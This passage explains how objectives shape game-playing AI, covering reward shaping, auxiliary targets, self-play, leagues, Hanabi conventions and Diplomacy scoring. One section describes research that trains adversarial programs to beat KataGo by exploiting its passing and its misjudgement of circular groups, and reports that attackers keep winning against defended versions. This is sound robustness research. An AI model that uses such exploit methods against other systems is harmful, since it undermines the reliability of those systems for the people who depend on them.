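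Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potentials, but acknowledged that the theorem's guarantees did not apply. For instance, a hero who spends or loses gold keeps the reward for gaining it, but would lose that reward under a potential based on gold. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which introduces a simpler strategy game for research, points out that OpenAI Five could earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning. The same is true of agents in Gym-μRTS, which receive 10 for a win and 1 for every resource they harvest.

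OpenAI Five still learned to win with these rewards. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. Taking towers and gaining gold usually help a team win, and the rewards were evidently close enough to the goal of winning.

The team also ran a smaller experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The program reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which a hand-written program scored 100. Berner and colleagues were surprised that it learned to beat that program consistently, though it needed far more games than the version with shaped rewards. It played the opening less well, but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. One would expect this if the result has less influence on decisions made long before it.

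The two versions also had different discount factors. The discount gave the version with shaped rewards a planning horizon of about three minutes. A win 45 minutes away was therefore worth less than a millionth of its full value, so early decisions depended almost entirely on the shaped rewards. For the version without them, Berner and colleagues extended the horizon to an hour, which left a win 45 minutes away with a little under half its value. Because the reward and the discount both changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of shaping.

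### Generals.io with and without shaping

More recent work on the browser game Generals.io gives a clearer comparison. Two players expand their territory and build up armies on a grid, and each sees only the area near their own squares. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, a base that doesn't move.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a program to imitate strong human players and then improved it through self-play. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, the program soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend off its attacks. They then added a potential based on how the program's land, army and castles (squares that produce extra units) compared with the opponent's. The new version built up an advantage first and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9 per cent of 2,000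 games against the version without shaping.

A potential does not change what the best play is, so the difference must come from what the two programs learned in the time available. It should then shrink with more training.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new program without human games or reward shaping. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount, although its training games lasted about 730 turns on average. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it competed in the game's public ranking for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and the other top-rated human by 32 to 18.

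The team also compared the two rewards directly in eight smaller training runs, four with shaping and four without. The potential was

Φ(s) = 0.3 · log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(l/l′)/log 1.3

where a and l are the program's totals of army and land, and a′ and l′ are the opponent's. Each of the two fractions stays between −1 and +1, and the potential is 0 at the end of the game. A program with 120 units against 100 and equal land has a potential of about 0.12. With 65 squares of land against 50, and equal armies, the potential is 0.3.

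After 24 hours, the shaped runs were ahead by 150 Elo points on average and won 75 per cent of their games against the others. After 48 hours, the average lead had fallen to about 90 points. Two of the four pairs were level by then, while in the other two the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the gap would narrow further with more training. Their main program trained on roughly ten times as many turns as these runs and reached superhuman play without shaping. They did not train a shaped version for as long, so it is unknown whether shaping would have made the final program stronger. A fast simulator helped make superhuman play without shaping possible. It can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, while the 2025 version managed about 3,500 on an ordinary 12-core processor. With so many games available, a program can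 still become strong even if it learns more slowly from each one.

The designers still had to help the program get started. In a normal game the two generals are at least 17 steps apart, and a program that moves at random almost never captures one, so it has almost no wins or losses to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in four further stages, up to 17 to 28 steps. The program moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

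This method, called a curriculum, changes the starting positions but not the reward. By the last stage the program is playing the normal game for the normal reward, so an early habit that works only at short distances will start to lose games. AlphaGo Zero did not need a curriculum, because even a game of random moves in Go has a winner once the program scores the board.

### Predicting something without rewarding it

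A program can also learn from what happens during a game without receiving any reward for it. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final score, and which player will own each point of the board. The score and ownership predictions are auxiliary targets, like Leela's prediction of how many moves are left.

Wu explains that training on the final ownership of the board helps because it shows the network which points it misjudged. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the network would need many such games to learn what went wrong from the results alone. On a full-size board, every finished game provides 361 ownership labels as well as the result.

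For each point, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the actual owner, multiplied by a weight of 1.5/361. If the network gave White a 10 per cent chance of owning a point that White ended up owning, that point adds about 0.01 to the loss. A 40-point corner misjudged to the same degree adds about 0.38, and the resulting corrections concentrate on that corner.

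Wu tested the effect of the ownership and score targets by training a version without them for about two days. It ended with a rating of 1,139, against 1,329 for the full version, and Wu estimates that it took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu removed six components in separate runs, and removing these targets slowed training the most. The targets were still helping at the end of the runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional.

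Some of the slowdown may have come from a direct effect on play, because KataGo's search gives some weight to the predicted score when it chooses moves. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, but the program never uses this prediction when it plays, so removing that target could affect play only through training. Training was about 1.3 times slower without it.

An auxiliary target trains the network to predict an outcome without rewarding the program for reaching it. If KataGo can win by giving up a corner, an accurate network predicts that the opponent will own the corner and that KataGo will win, and neither prediction counts against the move. A reward of 0.1 for every point in the corner would count against giving up the corner, and could make KataGo defend it and lose the game.

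## The opponent as part of the objective

A reward of +1 for a win does not settle how a program should play, because the chance of winning depends on the opponent. In noughts and crosses, taking the right edge was worth +0.5 to X against an opponent who tossed a coin, and 0 against one who always blocked. A complete objective therefore has to name the opponent. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

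E[z | π, σ]

which is the expected outcome when the program follows π and the opponent follows the policy σ. The same reward leads to different play depending on the designer's choice of σ.

### A fixed player, a perfect player and oneself

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference, with a win scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the opponent is a fixed player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then rock scores 0 on average, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. The best response, the policy that does best against this opponent, is to play paper every time. That policy is risky against anyone else, since an opponent who always plays scissors would win every game.

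A more cautious designer prepares for a perfect opponent, who knows the program's policy and gives the most damaging reply. The objective is then

max over π of (min over σ of E[z | π, σ])

A policy that achieves this maximum is a minimax policy. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move a third of the time. It averages 0 against every opponent, so nobody can beat it in the long run, but it also gains nothing from the player who favours rock. In chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns, a minimax policy doesn't need to randomise. The minimax value of a position in these games is the result of perfect play by both sides.

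In self-play, σ is π itself, which leaves the program with nothing to maximise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, E[z | π, π] is 0 for every policy, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other. Self-play instead treats the current opponent as fixed while it improves π, then replaces the opponent with the improved policy and repeats. This process may never produce a policy that is a best response to itself. If it does, the two copies are in equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game their policy is also a minimax policy.

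### Why self-play can go round in circles

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem with the same game. A program that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, yet the program never becomes harder to beat.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the program learns a best response to the average of all its past policies. If it has played rock once and paper three times, scissors scores +0.5 on average against that record, paper +0.25 and rock −0.75, so it switches to scissors. It keeps playing scissors until rock does better against the whole record. The latest choice keeps changing, but each move's share of the record approaches one third. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) notes that this average converges to an equilibrium in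 two-player zero-sum games.

Another remedy, regularisation, penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as choosing every move equally often. With a common form of penalty, weighted by τ, the best reply gives each move a probability proportional to e^(q/τ), where q is the move's expected outcome. Against the player who favours rock, a program with τ = 1 plays paper 42 per cent of the time instead of always. The best reply to that new policy is 28 per cent rock, 36 per cent paper and 36 per cent scissors. After a few more rounds, all three probabilities are close to one third.

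The right penalty depends on the size of the updates. With τ = 0.5, small swings between the three moves grow by about 15 per cent a round, but they die away if the program moves only halfway towards the best reply each round. A penalty also pulls the program away from the best policy in games where that policy is far from the reference policy, so designers usually reduce it as training goes on.

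### Positions that self-play leaves out

Cycling is less of a worry in Go and chess, where a player who beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too. But self-play in these games may still leave some of the opponent's options untried.

The training loss is an average over the positions in the program's own games. A mistake in a position that occurs once in a million games adds almost nothing to the loss. If the network gives a reply a very low probability, the search rarely examines that reply and the opposing copy rarely plays it. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's searches helps the program try single unusual moves, but a plan that takes thirty unusual moves in a row will hardly ever appear by chance.

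A minimax policy has to respond well to every possible reply. Self-play tests a policy only against the replies its current copy plays, so a program can be very strong in positions that arise in self-play and still lose badly in others.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Many of the game's strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The program first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself.

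Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the task. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious self-play, which wastes many games on opponents the program already beats. But plain self-play also led to more forgetting. The program's win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for fictitious self-play.

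AlphaStar's training therefore favours difficult past opponents. If the program beats an opponent with probability x, it plays that opponent with a frequency proportional to (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, for example, it plays an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. Combining this rule with plain self-play gave a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71 per cent.

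The full system, called the league, also trains programs to find weaknesses. Its three main agents, one for each playable race, are trained to beat all opponents. They play 35 per cent of their games by self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league. Three main exploiters play only against the current main agents, and six league exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters are periodically reset to the policy learned from human games, which encourages them to find new strategies.

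All these programs receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and they differ mainly in whom they play. A main exploiter that finds a trick that beats a main agent earns the full reward even if the trick fails against all other opponents, and the main agent then has to learn to counter it. In the simplified task, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

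After 44 days of training, which produced almost 900 saved players, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist repeated attempts to exploit it.

### Superhuman play without a league

More recent programs don't use this machinery. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that beat Pim Niemeijer, trains against itself with regularisation. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Bluffing is essential, and a bluff works only while the opponent doesn't expect it, so unregularised self-play tends to cycle.

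*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes how the team controlled this. Ataraxos begins with a strong penalty and large updates, and both shrink during training. When the team reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

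Regularisation also matters when Ataraxos chooses a move in a match. Its search simulates both sides with the trained network, and a penalty keeps the chosen policy close to the network's own. Without the penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search. The search had found moves that exploited how the network itself plays but failed against other opponents.

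In his match against the program, Niemeijer had the chance to look for its weaknesses. He knew the program would not adapt, had three weeks for the 20 games, and earned extra money for every win and draw, but he won only once. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, also used regularisation, so regularisation alone does not explain this success. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes how DeepNash discouraged new policies from moving too far from the previous one. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, over 30 times as many as Ataraxos, and still lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

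The Generals.io program is closer to plain self-play, since it always trains against its current version. Its only regularisation is a mild bonus for keeping its choices varied. For matches, Straka and colleagues use an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They suggest that averaging preserves answers to opponents the latest version no longer meets. After the early part of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points.

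This program won 22 of 23 games against its predecessor, which had trained in a population of three, and lost the other because of a connection failure. The two programs also differed in their networks and amount of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

Both programs show that superhuman play is possible without a league in some games with hidden information. StarCraft might still require one, since the experiments did not test these methods on it. Matches against people also do not show how the programs would fare against an opponent trained over millions of games to beat them.

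### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Because the attacker was trained to find a best response to one player, it did not need to play good Go.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. Its own network started with random parameters and learned only from the attacker's moves, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its search was similar to AlphaZero's, except that on KataGo's turns it drew a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would.

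A random player almost never beats KataGo, so Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with a curriculum. It first faced early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more. It could also learn from lost games by predicting who would own each point of the board, as KataGo does.

#### Passing too early

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

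The attacker secures a corner and leaves stray stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. KataGo loses under Tromp-Taylor scoring because it never captured the stray stones.

Some people disputed whether these wins should count. A human might well pass in the same position and treat the stray stones as dead, and they suggested that KataGo had learned, or was set up, to do the same. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it had trained under the rules they used.

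The wins were real under the objective in force, because the rules gave KataGo a z of −1. They are weaker evidence that KataGo misunderstood the position. The trick also worked mainly when KataGo searched little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

#### Misjudging circular groups

A new attacker, trained against this protected version with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, found a weakness that doesn't depend on how the board is scored. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, gradually surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

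The attacker used 600 simulations per move in these games:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Protected against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe in practice. At 4,096 simulations, it is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

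The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but those amateurs beat the attacker, so even superhuman Go has a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players beat several other strong Go programs in the same way, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

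### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move. It still won by capturing circular groups, but in a slightly different way.

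Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on circular positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a per cent of its games. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer network. KataGo's networks until then were convolutional. Such networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which KataGo's developer had suggested might make large rings hard to judge.

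New attackers trained against each defended program still won often:

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers captured circular groups, with differences in shape that a human would find unimportant. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network with a new method, getting KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

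The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, and that methods such as leagues or DeepNash's regularisation might find the weaknesses automatically.

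KataGo has since switched to transformers, but the losses of Tseng and colleagues' transformer program suggest that this change alone will not remove the weakness. Their program was much weaker, though, and the newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates in their tests don't show how well the 2026 networks would resist a new attacker.

### Playing against a weaker opponent

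Designers sometimes want a best response. In a piece-odds game, the stronger chess player starts without one or more pieces. If Leela Chess Zero starts without its queen, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so minimax rates them all the same.

Moves that lose against a perfect opponent can differ in value against a human. Suppose one move leads to a simple position that any good opponent would win, while another sets a trap that catches one human opponent in five and otherwise loses. A minimax player values both at −1. Against a human, the trap is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it is the better move.

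Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the project's first public piece-odds program. The program started without a knight and relied on the contempt setting to allow for a weaker opponent. Volunteers later trained separate networks for particular handicaps. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, these networks were much stronger than the ordinary network with contempt.

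*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports, with some uncertainty, that these networks trained against Maia, a family of fixed networks that imitate human moves, instead of against a copy of Leela. It adds that for a time, searching beyond about 1,000 simulations made the program play worse, because the search refuted its best ideas with replies that a human opponent would often have missed. In February 2025 the developers added Joshi's search-contempt, which makes the search assume a weaker opponent.

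The new networks also needed less search to choose reasonable moves and played better when several pieces were missing, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). An article on Lichess, the online chess server where these programs play, says Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse. Exchanges usually help the side with more material, because they leave fewer chances for complications.

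The results against strong players are striking:

- Without a knight, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, as Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.
- In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. It scored over 86 per cent in about 300 fast games, mainly against international masters, who rank just below grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) explains that the organisers then gave the humans an extra second per move.

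The fast games probably favoured Leela, because people fall into more traps when they have only about three minutes for the whole game.

Training for one kind of opponent and handicap has limits. The first odds network trained only on games in which White was the stronger player, so it was not prepared to give odds as Black. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a missing queen is worth about eight pawns at the start of a game and a missing rook about four. Two missing rooks should then be about as large a handicap as a missing queen, yet Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks. Its developers think this may change once they have a network trained for games without two rooks.

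## Games with partners or several rivals

Nearly all the programs described so far play a zero-sum game against one opponent or one opposing team. In games with partners, or with three or more rivals, several incompatible ways of playing can earn the same high reward. Two programs trained on the same reward may then play badly together, even though each plays well with copies of itself.

### What two-player zero-sum games guarantee

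Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, A and B. Player 1 uses the policy π_A in the first and π_B in the second, and player 2 uses σ_A and σ_B. Write V(π, σ) for player 1's expected outcome, which player 1 tries to raise and player 2 tries to lower. In an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching alone, so

V(π_A, σ_A) ≥ V(π_B, σ_A) ≥ V(π_B, σ_B) ≥ V(π_A, σ_B) ≥ V(π_A, σ_A)

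The first step holds because player 1 cannot gain by leaving π_A while player 2 uses σ_A. The second holds because player 2 cannot gain by leaving σ_B while player 1 uses π_B, and the other two work the same way. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four values are equal, and both equilibria have the same value. A player can therefore use a policy from one equilibrium against an opponent from the other without losing anything. This would apply to policies from two separate chess training runs if both runs reached an equilibrium, even if the policies had never played each other.

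Neither property holds in general for other games. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver keeps to the left or to the right. Both drivers receive the same reward:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | +1 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | +1 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium worth +1, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, worth only 0, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. If a driver from the keep-left equilibrium meets one from the keep-right equilibrium, they crash.

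Self-play will settle on one side by chance. If the program keeps left 51 per cent of the time, keeping left earns 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02 against its own copy, and keeping right earns −0.02. Training then makes left more common until the program always chooses it. Another run may drift to the right. The two programs would then earn −1 when paired with each other, although each earns the maximum with its own copy.

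Game theorists call the problem of choosing among such solutions equilibrium selection. A stable habit that solves it, such as driving on the right, is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) takes this sense of the word from the philosopher David Lewis and observes that programs acquire conventions when they learn a cooperative game by self-play.

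### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card, up to 25. They can see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends early if the players make three mistakes.

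Hints contain little information, so good players give them extra meanings. A hint about red cards might also mean "play your newest card". The reward is the same whichever meaning the players choose, as long as they choose the same one.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with SAD, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another, a test known as cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

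### How Other-Play changes the objective

Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected score when the two players follow the policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout changes nothing about the rules, and there are 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. During training, each player sees the colours in its own random arrangement. A private code in which red means "discard" then stops working, because one player's red may be the other's green. A code based on the numbers on the cards still works.

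Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained players match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Players trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, the only one a stranger can single out, and score 0.9.

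Other-Play cannot solve the driving problem. Swapping left and right leaves that game unchanged, so every policy gets an average score of 0 under Other-Play. Drivers need a convention from outside the game, such as a traffic law.

The Hanabi agents improved a great deal. The auxiliary target in the table is to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
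|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary target | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play cost the agents almost nothing with their own copies. Self-play scores therefore reveal little about how an agent will do with a stranger.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent from earlier self-play research. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, and the players knew Hanabi but were not experts. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents from other training runs of the same network, so even agents that work well together may be poor partners for people.

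Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't remove this convention because it works the same way for every colour. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) found that policies can be equally good under Other-Play's objective and still fail to coordinate with each other, and added a rule for choosing among them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents read each other's attention so they can agree on a choice during the game.

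### Matching human conventions

Agents from separate training runs can play alike and still play differently from people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested several kinds of Hanabi agent with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: those that had learned from records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players have written down.

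| Training method | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a strong bonus for varied moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 from the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by code from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

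(These scores are not comparable with those of the board game club, because Chirra and colleagues gave 0 points for any game that ended in three mistakes.)

The bonus for varied moves made agents from separate training runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they scored only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Off-belief learning, which at first trains agents to infer nothing from past moves beyond what those moves directly reveal, helped them play with bots trained on human games but didn't help with the written conventions.

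For the fourth method, a language model read the conventions, wrote a program to play the game, and improved it by testing it against copies of itself for up to two hours. These programs fitted in with the Will-Hanabi bot but were weaker players. The last method combined the two approaches. A neural network learned by self-play, with an extra term in its loss:

0.2 × (−log of the probability that the network gives to the move chosen by the code)

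When paired with a copy of itself, this network played almost as well as the best self-play agents. When paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, it scored more than the 21.05 points that the bot scores with itself.

Even without the written conventions, Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, nearly three times the score of off-belief learning. Chirra and colleagues note that language models share knowledge from their earlier training, which may help them coordinate. This knowledge probably includes more than memorized published solutions. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, but its programs did better in cross-play than every earlier method tested in them.

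The stated objective mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the self-play score in Overcooked V2 instead of the score with unfamiliar partners, more capable models achieved higher self-play scores, but their programs' scores also dropped more when paired with programs from other runs. None of these tests involved live human partners.

### Scoring a draw in Diplomacy

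In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can support another unit's move, including a rival's, and players can seldom win without such help. Research often uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk.

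Diplomacy is zero-sum because the total score is fixed, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore do not apply.

Many games end in a draw, and the value of a draw is not obvious. The rulebook, quoted in RoganJosh's *Moderate scoring systems* (2022), gives all surviving players an equal share. A common alternative, the sum-of-squares system, gives a player with C centres a share of C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centre counts.

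*Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts, uses a game that ended with England on 12 centres, Russia on 9, Turkey on 8 and Italy on 5. The table adds an invented continuation in which the other three eliminate Italy and divide its centres.

| Power | Centres | Equal shares | Sum of squares | Centres without Italy | Equal shares | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 13 | 33.3% | 43.3% |
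| Russia | 9 | 25.0% | 25.8% | 11 | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| Turkey | 8 | 25.0% | 20.4% | 10 | 33.3% | 25.6% |
| Italy | 5 | 25.0% | 8.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With equal-shares scoring, England should join the attack on Italy. With sum-of-squares scoring, England gains a centre by joining but loses 2.6 percentage points, because its rivals grow more.

As in chess, the value of a draw also determines how much risk is worth taking. With equal shares, any of the four players should give up the original draw for a more than 25 per cent chance of winning outright, even at the risk of elimination. Under sum of squares, England needs a 45.9 per cent chance of winning to justify the risk, while Italy needs only 8 per cent.

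Human players respond to these incentives. According to *Tournament Scoring*, equal shares encourage players to eliminate weak powers and keep safe alliances, while sum of squares leads to riskier play and fights over single centres. In Diplomacy World's *Fall 2020 Issue* (2020), Brandon Fogel describes a third system, Tribute, which takes points from the other survivors and gives them to whoever has the most centres. At one tournament, five of the seven first-round games ended with two or more players sharing the lead. Allies had a reason to finish level, since second place was worth little. The tournament's format also contributed, because many players thought a modest score would be enough to reach the final.

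A program can be scored by a different system from the one it trained for. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) introduced SearchBot, which learned from human games and then used search to maximise its sum-of-squares score. It played 116 anonymous games on a popular website, most of which divided draws equally. It averaged 26.6 per cent, against 14.3 per cent for an average player. Under sum-of-squares scoring, it would have scored 30.9 per cent in the same games.

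### A Diplomacy program without human data

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, with sum-of-squares scoring and no data from human games. They first used a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria against top human players and averaged 73 per cent in 13 games as France, the harder side.

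They then trained DORA on the full game and placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A program as good as the others would score 14.3 per cent.

| Single player | Six others | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot did not do well against six copies of DORA, and DORA did not beat six copies of SearchBot, so a difference in strength alone does not explain the results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the programs had probably learned different equilibria. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports it, because a support order for the wrong move achieves nothing.

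The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence. They had the same rules, reward and training method and differed only in their random starting point, so the reward cannot have determined which strategy each learned.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from networks that had learned from human games, and kept using the human-like network to propose moves. This program scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs. Human data had led it to a strategy that suited human-like players but was not strong against all opponents.

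### Keeping a program close to human play

In a later paper, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built human play into the objective. Their program, Diplodocus, uses a method called piKL, which maximises

expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates human players, and D measures how far the program's policy π is from τ. The penalty resembles the one in Ataraxos, but here it also helps to choose among equilibria.

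The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its expected score. Suppose people choose an attack with an expected score of 0.30 90 per cent of the time, and one with an expected score of 0.32 the other 10 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses the more common attack 88 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so 55 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.001 almost never. The penalty mainly affects choices between actions with similar expected scores, since a large enough difference in score outweighs it.

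When Diplodocus searches for a move, it models the players, itself included, with a range of λ values, from very human-like to almost purely score-seeking. It then chooses its own move with a low λ, so it plays mostly for points while predicting conventional play from others.

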